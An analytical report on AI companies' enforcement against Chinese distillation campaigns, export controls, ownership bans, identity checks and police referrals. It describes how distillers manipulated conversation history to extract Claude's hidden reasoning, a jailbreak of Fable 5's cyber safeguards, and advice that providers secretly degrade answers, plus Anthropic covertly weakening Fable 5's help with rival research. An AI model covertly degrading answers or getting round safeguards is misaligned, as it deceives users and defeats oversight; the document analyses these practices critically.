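Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. DeepSeek's exchange count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its entire February figure, though some of that growth may come from better detection, and an exchange is an imprecise unit. Over one ten-day stretch, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already harvested.

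Some of these requests came from the companies' own customers. Moonshot and DeepSeek had been forwarding some customer requests to Claude and presenting the answers as the work of their own models. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and replayed them to Claude later.

As a result, Anthropic's investigators could see the conversations of people who had never chosen to use Claude. Their report describes a user, probably affiliated with China's army, who asked for an analysis of camera footage tracking one person around Chengdu. Another user's requests exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. An employee of a Chinese technology company uploaded the full specifications and strategic aims of a major AI programme. Xiaomi's traffic included the names and contact details of hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages.

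Anthropic presents this as a privacy failure by the Chinese labs, which did send the data without asking anyone, as far as Anthropic can tell. But Anthropic then examined the material and published descriptions of it, so an investigation into copying produced intelligence about a foreign army and a police force. Anthropic generally shares findings with the authorities where appropriate, but it did not say whether it had shared these conversations. The usual defense of monitoring, that customers agreed to it, doesn't apply to these users because they had no contract with Anthropic and had never seen its terms.

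### The October defences and what they cost

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. These figures count only the extraction that Anthropic can detect, and distillers can still train on Claude's final answers. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

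Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one of the new methods, which changes how developers' software communicates with Claude. The API returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted block, and the developer's program sends that block back with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it was. Distillers had been altering earlier parts of the conversation to make Claude reveal what was in the block. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and the request fails if any of them have changed.

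Legitimate programs also change earlier messages. They shorten a long history to save space, insert reminders, or swap the available tools partway through a job. Their developers must now either rebuild those steps with features Anthropic provides or let the API discard the affected reasoning. If the reasoning is discarded, Claude may produce significantly more output, which the customer pays for. Anthropic first applied the rule to API accounts created from 31 August 2026, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2, which it released ten weeks later, the rule applies to every API account.

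The change also benefits customers. On several recent models, only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use the block, so private information in the reasoning stays hidden if somebody leaks a transcript.

Anthropic also added a two-stage classifier against extraction. 许 reported that its false-positive rate was below 0.1%, close to that of the safeguards against bioweapons. If that means one harmless request in a thousand, a company whose agents send 10,000 requests a day should expect about ten wrongful blocks daily. The company would normally pay for them, because since 24 September Anthropic has normally charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also get tighter usage limits.

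OpenAI has done the same. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes an effort that began in early July to extract the company's models' protected reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in an internal test of OpenAI's later defences, attempts to recover reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

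O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. When an AI agent works alone on a long task, mistakes often show first in its reasoning, and a customer who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it does damage. Hiding the reasoning reduces safety in this respect, although the companies defend it partly on safety grounds. The effect may be modest where customers still get a useful summary, but a summary can leave out the step that would have alarmed them.

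### Sharing evidence with other companies and the government

In February, Anthropic announced that it was sharing technical indicators of distillation with other AI labs, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". These might include internet addresses or other traces that help another company recognise the same operator. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to gain access to US models.

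On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities based mainly in China were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil US models. Security Management reported that the government planned to tell US AI companies about attempted distillation, help them coordinate against it and work with them on best practices. Information would therefore flow both ways between the government and the companies. The State Department then sent a cable that, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February.

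On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies...* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called it the US government's most detailed public account of the practice so far. The agencies accused six companies: the original three plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

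The agencies have good reason to want AI companies, cloud platforms and the services that route requests between models to compare what they see, because a campaign spread across several providers may look small to each. But the warning signs the agencies recommend watching for include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A start-up launching a popular product could show all three. If one provider wrongly marks it as a distiller and passes the indicator on, the start-up could have trouble with several suppliers at once. Anthropic's February post does not describe how a customer would learn of such an error or get the indicator withdrawn.

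### The advice to alter answers secretly

The advisory also tells companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, to make copying less useful. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that companies are to do this without telling the user. Three months earlier, Anthropic had apologised for secretly weakening Fable 5's help with rival AI research.

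Secrecy has a clearer purpose here than it had in June. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Operators who are banned know that they need new accounts. If they instead receive bad answers without knowing it, they keep paying for them and train their model on them.

The agencies' summary refers to "suspected" attempts, while Hsiao describes the recommendation as covering "high-confidence" malicious requests, a much stricter standard. Under the looser standard, a company could give wrong answers to anyone whose traffic resembled a distiller's. Even the stricter standard needs some outside check, because a customer who receives a subtly worse answer has no decision to appeal.

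Even when Anthropic is highly confident that an account is being used for distillation, it also may not know who will read the answers. If Anthropic had altered its replies to Moonshot's accounts, some of the errors would have reached Moonshot's customers, who believed they were using a different model. One of them was an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company. Proxy networks create the same problem, since their traffic includes people who only want an answer to a question. Any errors learned by a Chinese model would also reach that model's users, including people in the United States and Europe.

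Outside safety testing would suffer too. Evaluators send long runs of similar prompts and often ask a model to show its reasoning, so they can easily be mistaken for distillers. If a company secretly altered the model's answers to them, they would publish false results about the model's capabilities or safety. A company that follows the agencies' advice therefore has to tell safety researchers and evaluators what it is doing and exempt their accounts.

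The tactic may not work for long. The agencies report that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. An alteration small enough to pass those checks might do little harm to the copy. Anthropic's September report describes a simpler approach, in which the company blocks requests and bans accounts once it is confident they belong to a campaign.

### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

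Anthropic's main safety argument against distillation, as stated in February, is that dangerous capabilities could spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, is more cautious. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that malicious actors may copy a model's core abilities without necessarily copying its safety measures.

The stronger version is correct for safeguards outside the model. Classifiers, account analysis and bans are separate systems, so nobody can reproduce them by training on Claude's answers. But a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests shows up in its answers, so it could partly carry over. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, tested how another habit spreads. The teacher was a small model that favoured gambles and sometimes made up justifications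 for breaking a rule. Models trained on its responses learned to rationalise too, even from examples in which no answer could have broken the rule. That experiment concerned a bad habit, but it shows that distillation can pass on more than skill. A copier who doesn't want the refusals can remove them from the data before training.

Outside testing supports part of Anthropic's case. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi's abilities in areas with both peaceful and dangerous uses were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it refused significantly fewer requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Some of the researchers were in an Anthropic fellowship programme, though others came from Brown University and elsewhere.

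The evaluation shows that a capable model with weaker refusals exists, but not how much of Kimi's ability came from Claude. Moonshot could have added stronger safeguards whatever the source of its training data. A developer that never distilled another company's model could also release a powerful model with few protections. Distillation makes this danger worse if it lets a less careful company reach a given level of ability sooner.

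Zhipu is the best example of that. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it built a set of hacking challenges and collected a leading US model's solutions to them, using Claude mainly to grade the answers. It had tried Fable first but gave up because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interfered. A classifier that Anthropic built to stop hackers also stopped a competitor from copying Fable's hacking skills, and few people would call that function creep.

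Most of the other campaigns targeted coding, reasoning and software tool use. Anthropic argues that these campaigns are dangerous too, because its research found that a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either. That is plausible, since general reasoning helps with almost everything. But the safety case for policing ordinary coding data depends heavily on how large this effect is, and Anthropic did not give a figure in its September report.

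### The replies, and the charge of protectionism

The Chinese embassy called the White House memorandum "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Anthropic's accounts of the campaigns describe evidence that Anthropic itself holds, and they include no response from the companies it accuses.

The agencies' advisory gives the accusations official support, but some of its details are wrong or odd. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and use for free. These problems don't undermine the main accusation, which several US companies support from their own records, but they are a reason to check the evidence before a government or cloud provider acts against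 a named company.

Critics also found the complaint somewhat hypocritical, since AI companies trained their own models on other people's work. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) included the joke "How the turn tables" in its headline. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make using stolen credit cards and fake accounts acceptable.

A more serious charge is that the companies and the government are presenting commercial protection as national security. The advisory's opening summary gives that charge some support, because it emphasizes proprietary capabilities, development costs and the threat to "U.S. technological leadership" and doesn't mention copied models losing their safeguards. Anthropic argued in February that distillation undermines export controls, which it values because they preserve America's lead.

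Defenders reply that the lead in AI is itself a security matter. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese developers can keep the gains from each US model they distil, just as AI may be about to speed up its own development. They could then pass those gains to China's security services. Axios reported that Kratsios was less alarmed and thought the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time. If distillers depend on a steady supply of new answers from US models, better detection could make them fall behind.

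Distillers pay for what they use, and Anthropic reported that enforcing its rules against them meant turning away trillions of tokens of traffic and a meaningful amount of revenue. The policy is therefore hard to explain as a way to raise short-term profit. It would still make sense for purely commercial reasons over a longer period, because a cheap copy of Claude could cost Anthropic far more than the lost sales.

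When a company only blocks accounts, it hardly matters which motive is stronger, because any company may refuse to serve customers who use stolen cards and false names to copy its product. A company needs a stronger safety justification when it goes further, by tracing accounts to individual researchers, examining the conversations of a rival's customers or circulating suspicions among suppliers. It needs the strongest justification when it deliberately gives someone a wrong answer.

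## Regional bans, export controls and sanctions

AI companies refuse some customers because of their location, ownership or nationality. Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude to companies in China, so it would have turned DeepSeek and Moonshot away even if they had never copied anything. Three kinds of rule can lead to a refusal: regional bans, export controls and sanctions.

A regional ban is a company's own decision not to serve a place. No law requires it, and the company enforces it like any other term of service. Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technology a company may supply, and to whom. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the most relevant controls, and a company may need a licence before it supplies a controlled item. Sanctions forbid dealings with listed people and organisations and, in a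 few cases, with whole countries, almost regardless of the product. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces them, and it can fine a company that did not know it was serving a sanctioned person.

The same customer can be allowed under one of these rules and barred under another. The table shows how the rules apply to four hypothetical customers, only the last of whom has any link to a sanctioned party. The June 2026 order was an export control that briefly barred all foreign nationals from using two Claude models.

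| Customer | Anthropic's regional and ownership rules | June 2026 order | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen working in Beijing | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chinese citizen working for a British firm in London | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| US citizen at a Singapore company that a Chinese firm owns | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| North Korean government worker posing as an American | Barred | Barred | Barred |

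### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Most customers never receive the model itself, which runs in the provider's data centre, and only the answers cross a border. For years the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated that kind of arrangement as outside its rules. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the bureau concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and it repeated this in 2014. It also considered that a foreigner could use software on a US server without an export taking place, provided the user could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

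On that reading, someone in Shanghai who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet has not received an export. An answer containing controlled technology, such as design details for a weapon, could still be an export, so the provider would need to know what the answer contained as well as who asked for it.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration declined to enforce them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed the export classification for weights. The same rule tightened control over remote use of advanced chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies that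 are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Wiley's lawyers concluded that the rule narrows the bureau's earlier position without entirely overturning it. The rule regulates chips and the data centres that hold them, so it doesn't settle how export controls apply to a customer who only buys a model's answers.

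### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, and in September 2025 it began refusing Chinese-owned companies elsewhere too. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not offer its products, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in such places. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called this the first public move by a major US AI firm to block customers because of foreign ownership, and reported that it could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions. OpenAI's published rule is based on location. The company lists the countries where it supports its API and warns that it may suspend accounts that use or offer the service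 elsewhere.

Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where its staff work or what they want. A subsidiary in Singapore might therefore use Claude to build something that China's army later used. The announcement also warned that such companies could distil Claude and then "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. This second reason is partly commercial, though Anthropic gave up a good deal of money to act on it.

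The argument from legal compulsion is strongest for a subsidiary that shares data and engineers with its parent, and much weaker for, say, a hotel chain that uses Claude to answer guests' emails. The rule treats both alike because it depends on who could give the company orders, not on what the company has done. The rule is also less precise than the 50% figure suggests, because a smaller stake can still bring a company under it if that stake confers control, and Anthropic has to decide when it does.

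Enforcing the ownership rule takes different information from enforcing a ban on a country. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not who owns a company in Singapore. Anthropic needs company records for that, and the records may name a holding company whose own owners are hard to trace. A ban based on ownership therefore gives the provider a reason to collect business documents from customers it doesn't suspect of anything.

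Anthropic announced the rule openly and explained it, so it doesn't have the imperceptible quality that Koops associates with function creep. Over a year later, BIS adopted a similar test for remote use of chips, based on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered.

### North Korean workers with American names

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that North Korean operatives had used Claude to fraudulently get and keep remote jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies in the United States. Claude helped them invent professional backgrounds, complete coding tests during the application and then do the work. Their wages went to the North Korean government in violation of international sanctions.

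The scheme was older than language models, and the FBI had already reported on it. But the regime used to spend years training each worker, which limited how many it could place. Anthropic found that people who could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English were now passing technical interviews.

Closing the accounts of workers for the North Korean government is the easiest trade-related enforcement in this period to defend. Anthropic would have had good grounds to do it even without sanctions, because the workers were deceiving their employers. It already monitored for fraud, so it did not have to start looking for a new kind of harm. Sanctions law added another reason, since serving these workers could expose Anthropic to penalties even if it believed they were Americans.

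This kind of enforcement still carries a risk for other users. Nearly everything the workers asked for was legitimate in itself, and was illicit because of who they were. Anthropic illustrated the case with simulated prompts, written by its own staff, that showed gaps in technical knowledge and unfamiliarity with American language and culture. A programmer who has just moved to the United States might ask much the same questions before an interview. The false identities and the known technical traces of the scheme are far better evidence than awkward English. Anthropic shared its findings with the authorities, so a mistaken match could have consequences for an innocent person beyond the loss of an account.

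### The order that cut off Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, described the order as the first export control to target specific AI models and reported that it covered Anthropic's own foreign-born employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and applied inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

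The department acted after Amazon, according to Cybersecurity Dive, warned the government that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that a coalition of leading security experts had made the same argument. If they were right, the order denied foreign attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

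The government had reason to act quickly. Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards, and within days another company had got past one of them. Officials could not have known at once how widely the technique would work. That uncertainty justifies a pause to investigate, but not restricting access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order as written, it would have cut off a Canadian hospital defending its network while leaving an American criminal with access.

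The dispute ended after Anthropic, working closely with the government, trained a new version of its classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

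The settlement made Fable 5 less useful to ordinary programmers. Its cybersecurity filter already blocked a wider margin of probably harmless requests than Anthropic had set for any earlier launch, and the new classifier flagged still more during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic maintained that Amazon's technique had only unlocked requests within that margin, which involved routine defensive work. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see how nearly three weeks without Fable 5, followed by more false positives, was a proportionate response.

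The classifier was meant to stop hackers both before and after the order, which makes this case quite different from adding a filter for rival AI research. But a department used its power over exports to obtain a stricter safety filter, and so gained a say in where the classifier's boundary lay. The stricter filter applied to Americans and foreigners alike.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that the government's role in evaluating models before release was still unsettled and that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's account gives no legal theory for treating the use of a hosted model as an export. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers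 at the government's request, with no order it could have challenged.

The episode also widened what the government learns from monitoring. Anthropic committed to notifying officials quickly of significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to giving them its threat intelligence reports before publication. Some of this built on nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Sharing this information has a sound security purpose, since officials who hear early about a serious attack technique can warn the people it threatens. But Anthropic made these promises to a department that had just shut down its best product. The company called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers, which would at least let outsiders see the terms.

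### Checking who the customer is

To enforce any rule in this section, a company has to know something about the customer. The two main methods are comparing the details people enter at sign-up with government lists and asking for documents. OpenAI does both, and Anthropic asks for documents. Both use the same contractor, Persona.

OpenAI screens users against sanctions lists in the background. In a case study published by Persona, Jake Brill, who led product for the OpenAI team that deals with large-scale abuse, said that asking everyone for a government ID had seemed excessive. The team chose sanctions screening to make sure "bad people" weren't using the service. Persona screens OpenAI's users in 225 countries and territories, over 99% of them automatically.

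Screening against sanctions lists has a good legal justification, but the safety argument for it is weak. Governments put people on sanctions lists for many reasons, from terrorism to corruption, and someone planning a first cyberattack is unlikely to be on one.

Document checks came later. In April 2025 Biometric Update reported that OpenAI would verify developers' organisations before giving them its advanced models, to "mitigate unsafe use of AI". The current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* are broader. The company may ask for a passport or similar document, a selfie, company records, a tax number and a description of how the customer intends to use its products. Its review may include "compliance or risk screening", and businesses must now also be verified to advertise with OpenAI.

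OpenAI also combines these purposes in a single job. Its advertisement for an analyst in London lists fraud, impersonation, sanctions, misuse of access and coordinated abuse among the matters that person will investigate. This is efficient because the same fake company may be involved in several of them. It also means that an investigator looking into something quite different may see a document that someone supplied to get access to a better model.

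Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar process for certain capabilities and for routine checks. Individuals show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as during an appeal. The company promises to use the data only to confirm identity, but its reasons for doing so are to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. Those reasons would cover a regional ban, an ownership rule and a sanctions check. Anthropic will also hand over the data in response to valid legal process.

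None of this would necessarily have helped in June. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually don't show nationality. Another order like the one for Fable 5 would give companies a strong reason to demand passports from everyone, including the citizens it was not meant to affect.

### The Persona files

Users learned more about these checks by accident on 16 February 2026, when a researcher who publishes as Celeste and two colleagues reported finding 53 megabytes of Persona's source code on a publicly accessible server. Gioino (2026) summarised the findings for Fortune in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*. The code described 269 kinds of check, including facial comparison against watchlists and searches for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage. It could also file reports on suspicious transactions with financial authorities, and readers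 soon concluded that Persona was sending ChatGPT users' data to the government.

Persona denied it. Harris (2026), the company's director of security, wrote in *Post-incident review* that the server was a test environment with no customer data and had never had a federal customer. The exposed code was a readable version of what any visitor's browser already downloads. Persona later told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026).

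Celeste (2026) published emails from Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, in *the watchers, pt. 2*. Song wrote that OpenAI's list check compares only a name, a date of birth and a country with public sanctions and warning lists such as OFAC's. He said the check involves no facial recognition, keeps no data and sends nothing to the financial authorities, and that OpenAI's limit for keeping data from the separate identity checks is one year.

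Celeste could not confirm most of this from outside, though Song made the statements knowing they would be made public. Public certificate records do show that the list-checking service had been running since November 2023, about a year and a half before OpenAI announced identity checks. Song also did not say which lists OpenAI uses. The emails mention OFAC's, whereas Persona advertises more than 100 lists from around the world in its case study. The difference matters to users who are named on one of those lists but not on OFAC's.

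Song said that across all of Persona's customers, more than 99% of matches against watchlists and lists of politically exposed people are false. Twenty entries on the lists cause over 40% of the errors, presumably because they contain common names. OpenAI's rate may be lower, since it tuned the matching rules to cut matches by more than 40% before adopting the service. But OpenAI had 100 million users when it chose Persona. If 1 in 1,000 had matched and 99% of those matches were wrong, 99,000 innocent people would have faced further checks.

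The list check relies on details that the user types in, so a sanctioned person can pass by giving a false name. It also stops people who are not sanctioned but truthfully give a name that matches one on the list.

Document checks create other problems. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a solo developer described submitting a Taiwanese ID card in Chinese for an account in English. The system reported a mismatch and locked, so the developer could not try again with a passport. Another developer asked in *Organization Verification Policy* whether people with Russian passports were barred from verification regardless of where they lived. Forum posts can't show how common such cases are, but OpenAI's rules make them hard to fix. Staff cannot manually override a result or give details of a decision, and some customers may be unable to appeal. Rejected customers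 keep the access they already had. Anthropic lets people who fail verification contact its staff for a review, which is better for someone who failed only because their document was unusual.

### Resellers and the duty to know customers

People determined to evade the rules can more easily do so by buying access from resellers. About six tenants of one Beijing office building sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026), an article in Lawfare, describes how such resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward each request through accounts registered abroad. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, from DeepLearning.AI, the trade supports services that supply phone numbers for sign-up checks and identity brokers who create fake credentials. Some parts of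 it exploit people who provide their biometric data. Stricter identity checks raise the resellers' costs, but they also raise the price of real people's biometric data and passports.

The Lawfare article argues that the US government already has the tools to act against resellers. The three kinds of rule would affect resellers differently. A company that enforces its own regional ban can close accounts, but the larger networks replace them. Export controls would reach a reseller most easily if access to a hosted model counted as an export, but the law is unsettled on whether it does. Sanctions avoid that question, because if the Treasury listed a large reseller, US companies could not deal with it whatever it was selling. Foreign banks and payment services would also have reason to drop it. That would put pressure on the business that profits from the evasion without requiring another document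 from ordinary users.

Under the November chip rule, the licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows, so companies that sell chips or run data centres need to find out where their customers' ultimate parents are based. Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to companies covered by the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster advised cloud providers and data centre operators to reassess how they check customers. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change. AI companies that run their models in data centres covered by the rule may have to ask business customers about ownership, even if they have no ownership ban of their own.

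That is reasonable to ask of a company renting thousands of chips, because the stakes are high, such customers are few, and a business of that size can produce its records. The case is much weaker for someone paying for a monthly subscription. The bans have probably kept many Chinese companies from building openly on Claude, but the distillers still got millions of exchanges through. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that obeys the rules loses all access, while a less scrupulous competitor in Beijing can keep using Claude through a paid reseller.

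## Reporting users to the police

A referral is an AI company's own decision to report a user to the police or another authority. It can be more serious for the user than a ban, which ends their dealings with the company, because it can bring armed officers to their door. In June 2025, OpenAI mentioned notifying the police about egregious misuse in biology. Two months later, it told users it might also report them for planning ordinary violence.

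According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), when the company detected a user planning to harm others, it passed the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers, who could ban the account. If they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to somebody else, OpenAI might refer the case to the police. It would not report users who were at risk of harming themselves, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Conversations about harming somebody else are just as private, but another person's safety is also at stake.

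Most of the post was about how ChatGPT treats people in mental distress. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, described the passage on the police as buried in the middle and reported that people were incensed. The setting was part of the problem, because OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that people brought ChatGPT their most personal troubles, and someone who confides in it during a crisis is more likely than most users to write something alarming.

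### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI was already deciding whether to report violent users before it published that policy. In June 2025, its automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The user had asked about scenarios involving gun violence. After reviewing the account, OpenAI banned it but did not contact the police. The Wall Street Journal later reported that employees had considered alerting law enforcement before the company decided against it.

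In February 2026 the former user killed eight people and injured 27, according to Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February. She wrote that in June 2025 OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She said it had since made its criteria more flexible, so a case could qualify even if the user had not discussed a target, a weapon or a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it now. Mental health and behavioural experts were helping to assess difficult cases.

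The letter does not describe the messages, so it is hard to judge either the original decision or the new criteria. People rarely type out a complete plan, and a rule that requires one will miss many dangerous people. But if the messages looked like fiction or idle curiosity, a rule loose enough to flag them would also flag many harmless users, such as novelists. The chat logs, now the subject of litigation, might show whether the messages looked like that.

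O'Leary said OpenAI had made the changes over the preceding several months, so it had probably begun them before the shooting. She did not mention any review of accounts it had closed under the older criteria. Rechecking past bans for violence would be a far smaller job than scanning all of ChatGPT's traffic, and it might have led OpenAI to report this account to the police before February.

After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI also discovered that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. Banning a user without referring them to the police can therefore leave the police unaware of them, while the company loses track of someone it had already identified as a concern.

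The letter promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that in April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. A few days later the company published a fuller policy on violence, which did not mention Tumbler Ridge.

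Under that policy, OpenAI investigates the most serious cases in more depth, using "structured criteria" that it has not specified. OpenAI now says that it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk, whereas in August 2025 it said only that it "may" do so. Both versions require the danger to be imminent, but reviewers can now decide that it is even if the user has named no date. Reviewers therefore have more discretion, although the main words of the standard are almost the same. This resembles the unnoticed change that Koops described, except that OpenAI explained it to a government and then to the public.

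### Over 200 referrals, and few details

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year, but it gave almost no other information about them. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the countries and agencies involved, how many cases concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or any figure for an earlier quarter. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) noted that OpenAI had also not said how many accounts it had banned.

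Two hundred is a small number for a service with more than a billion users. This suggests that the reviewers are selective, but it doesn't show whether they selected the right people. OpenAI can give a more precise count than this. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child sexual abuse that the company sent to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, which is over 300 times the rate of its violence referrals.

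OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of telling ChatGPT for two months how he meant to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

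If the accusation is true, OpenAI may have saved a child's life. The man's lawyer denies the accusation and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because they might show that the two were writing a story, that ChatGPT had encouraged him, or that he kept returning to the plan after ChatGPT had tried to talk him out of it. Without them, an investigator can't tell which of these happened, and 54 days is a long time to hold someone on such incomplete evidence.

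His case also cannot be one of the 200 that OpenAI counted from July to September. He had been detained for 54 days by 13 August, so his detention began around 20 June.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will contain anonymised examples and "relevant data", but as Rijo noted, OpenAI has not committed to breaking down its referrals by country or publishing the number of accounts it bans.

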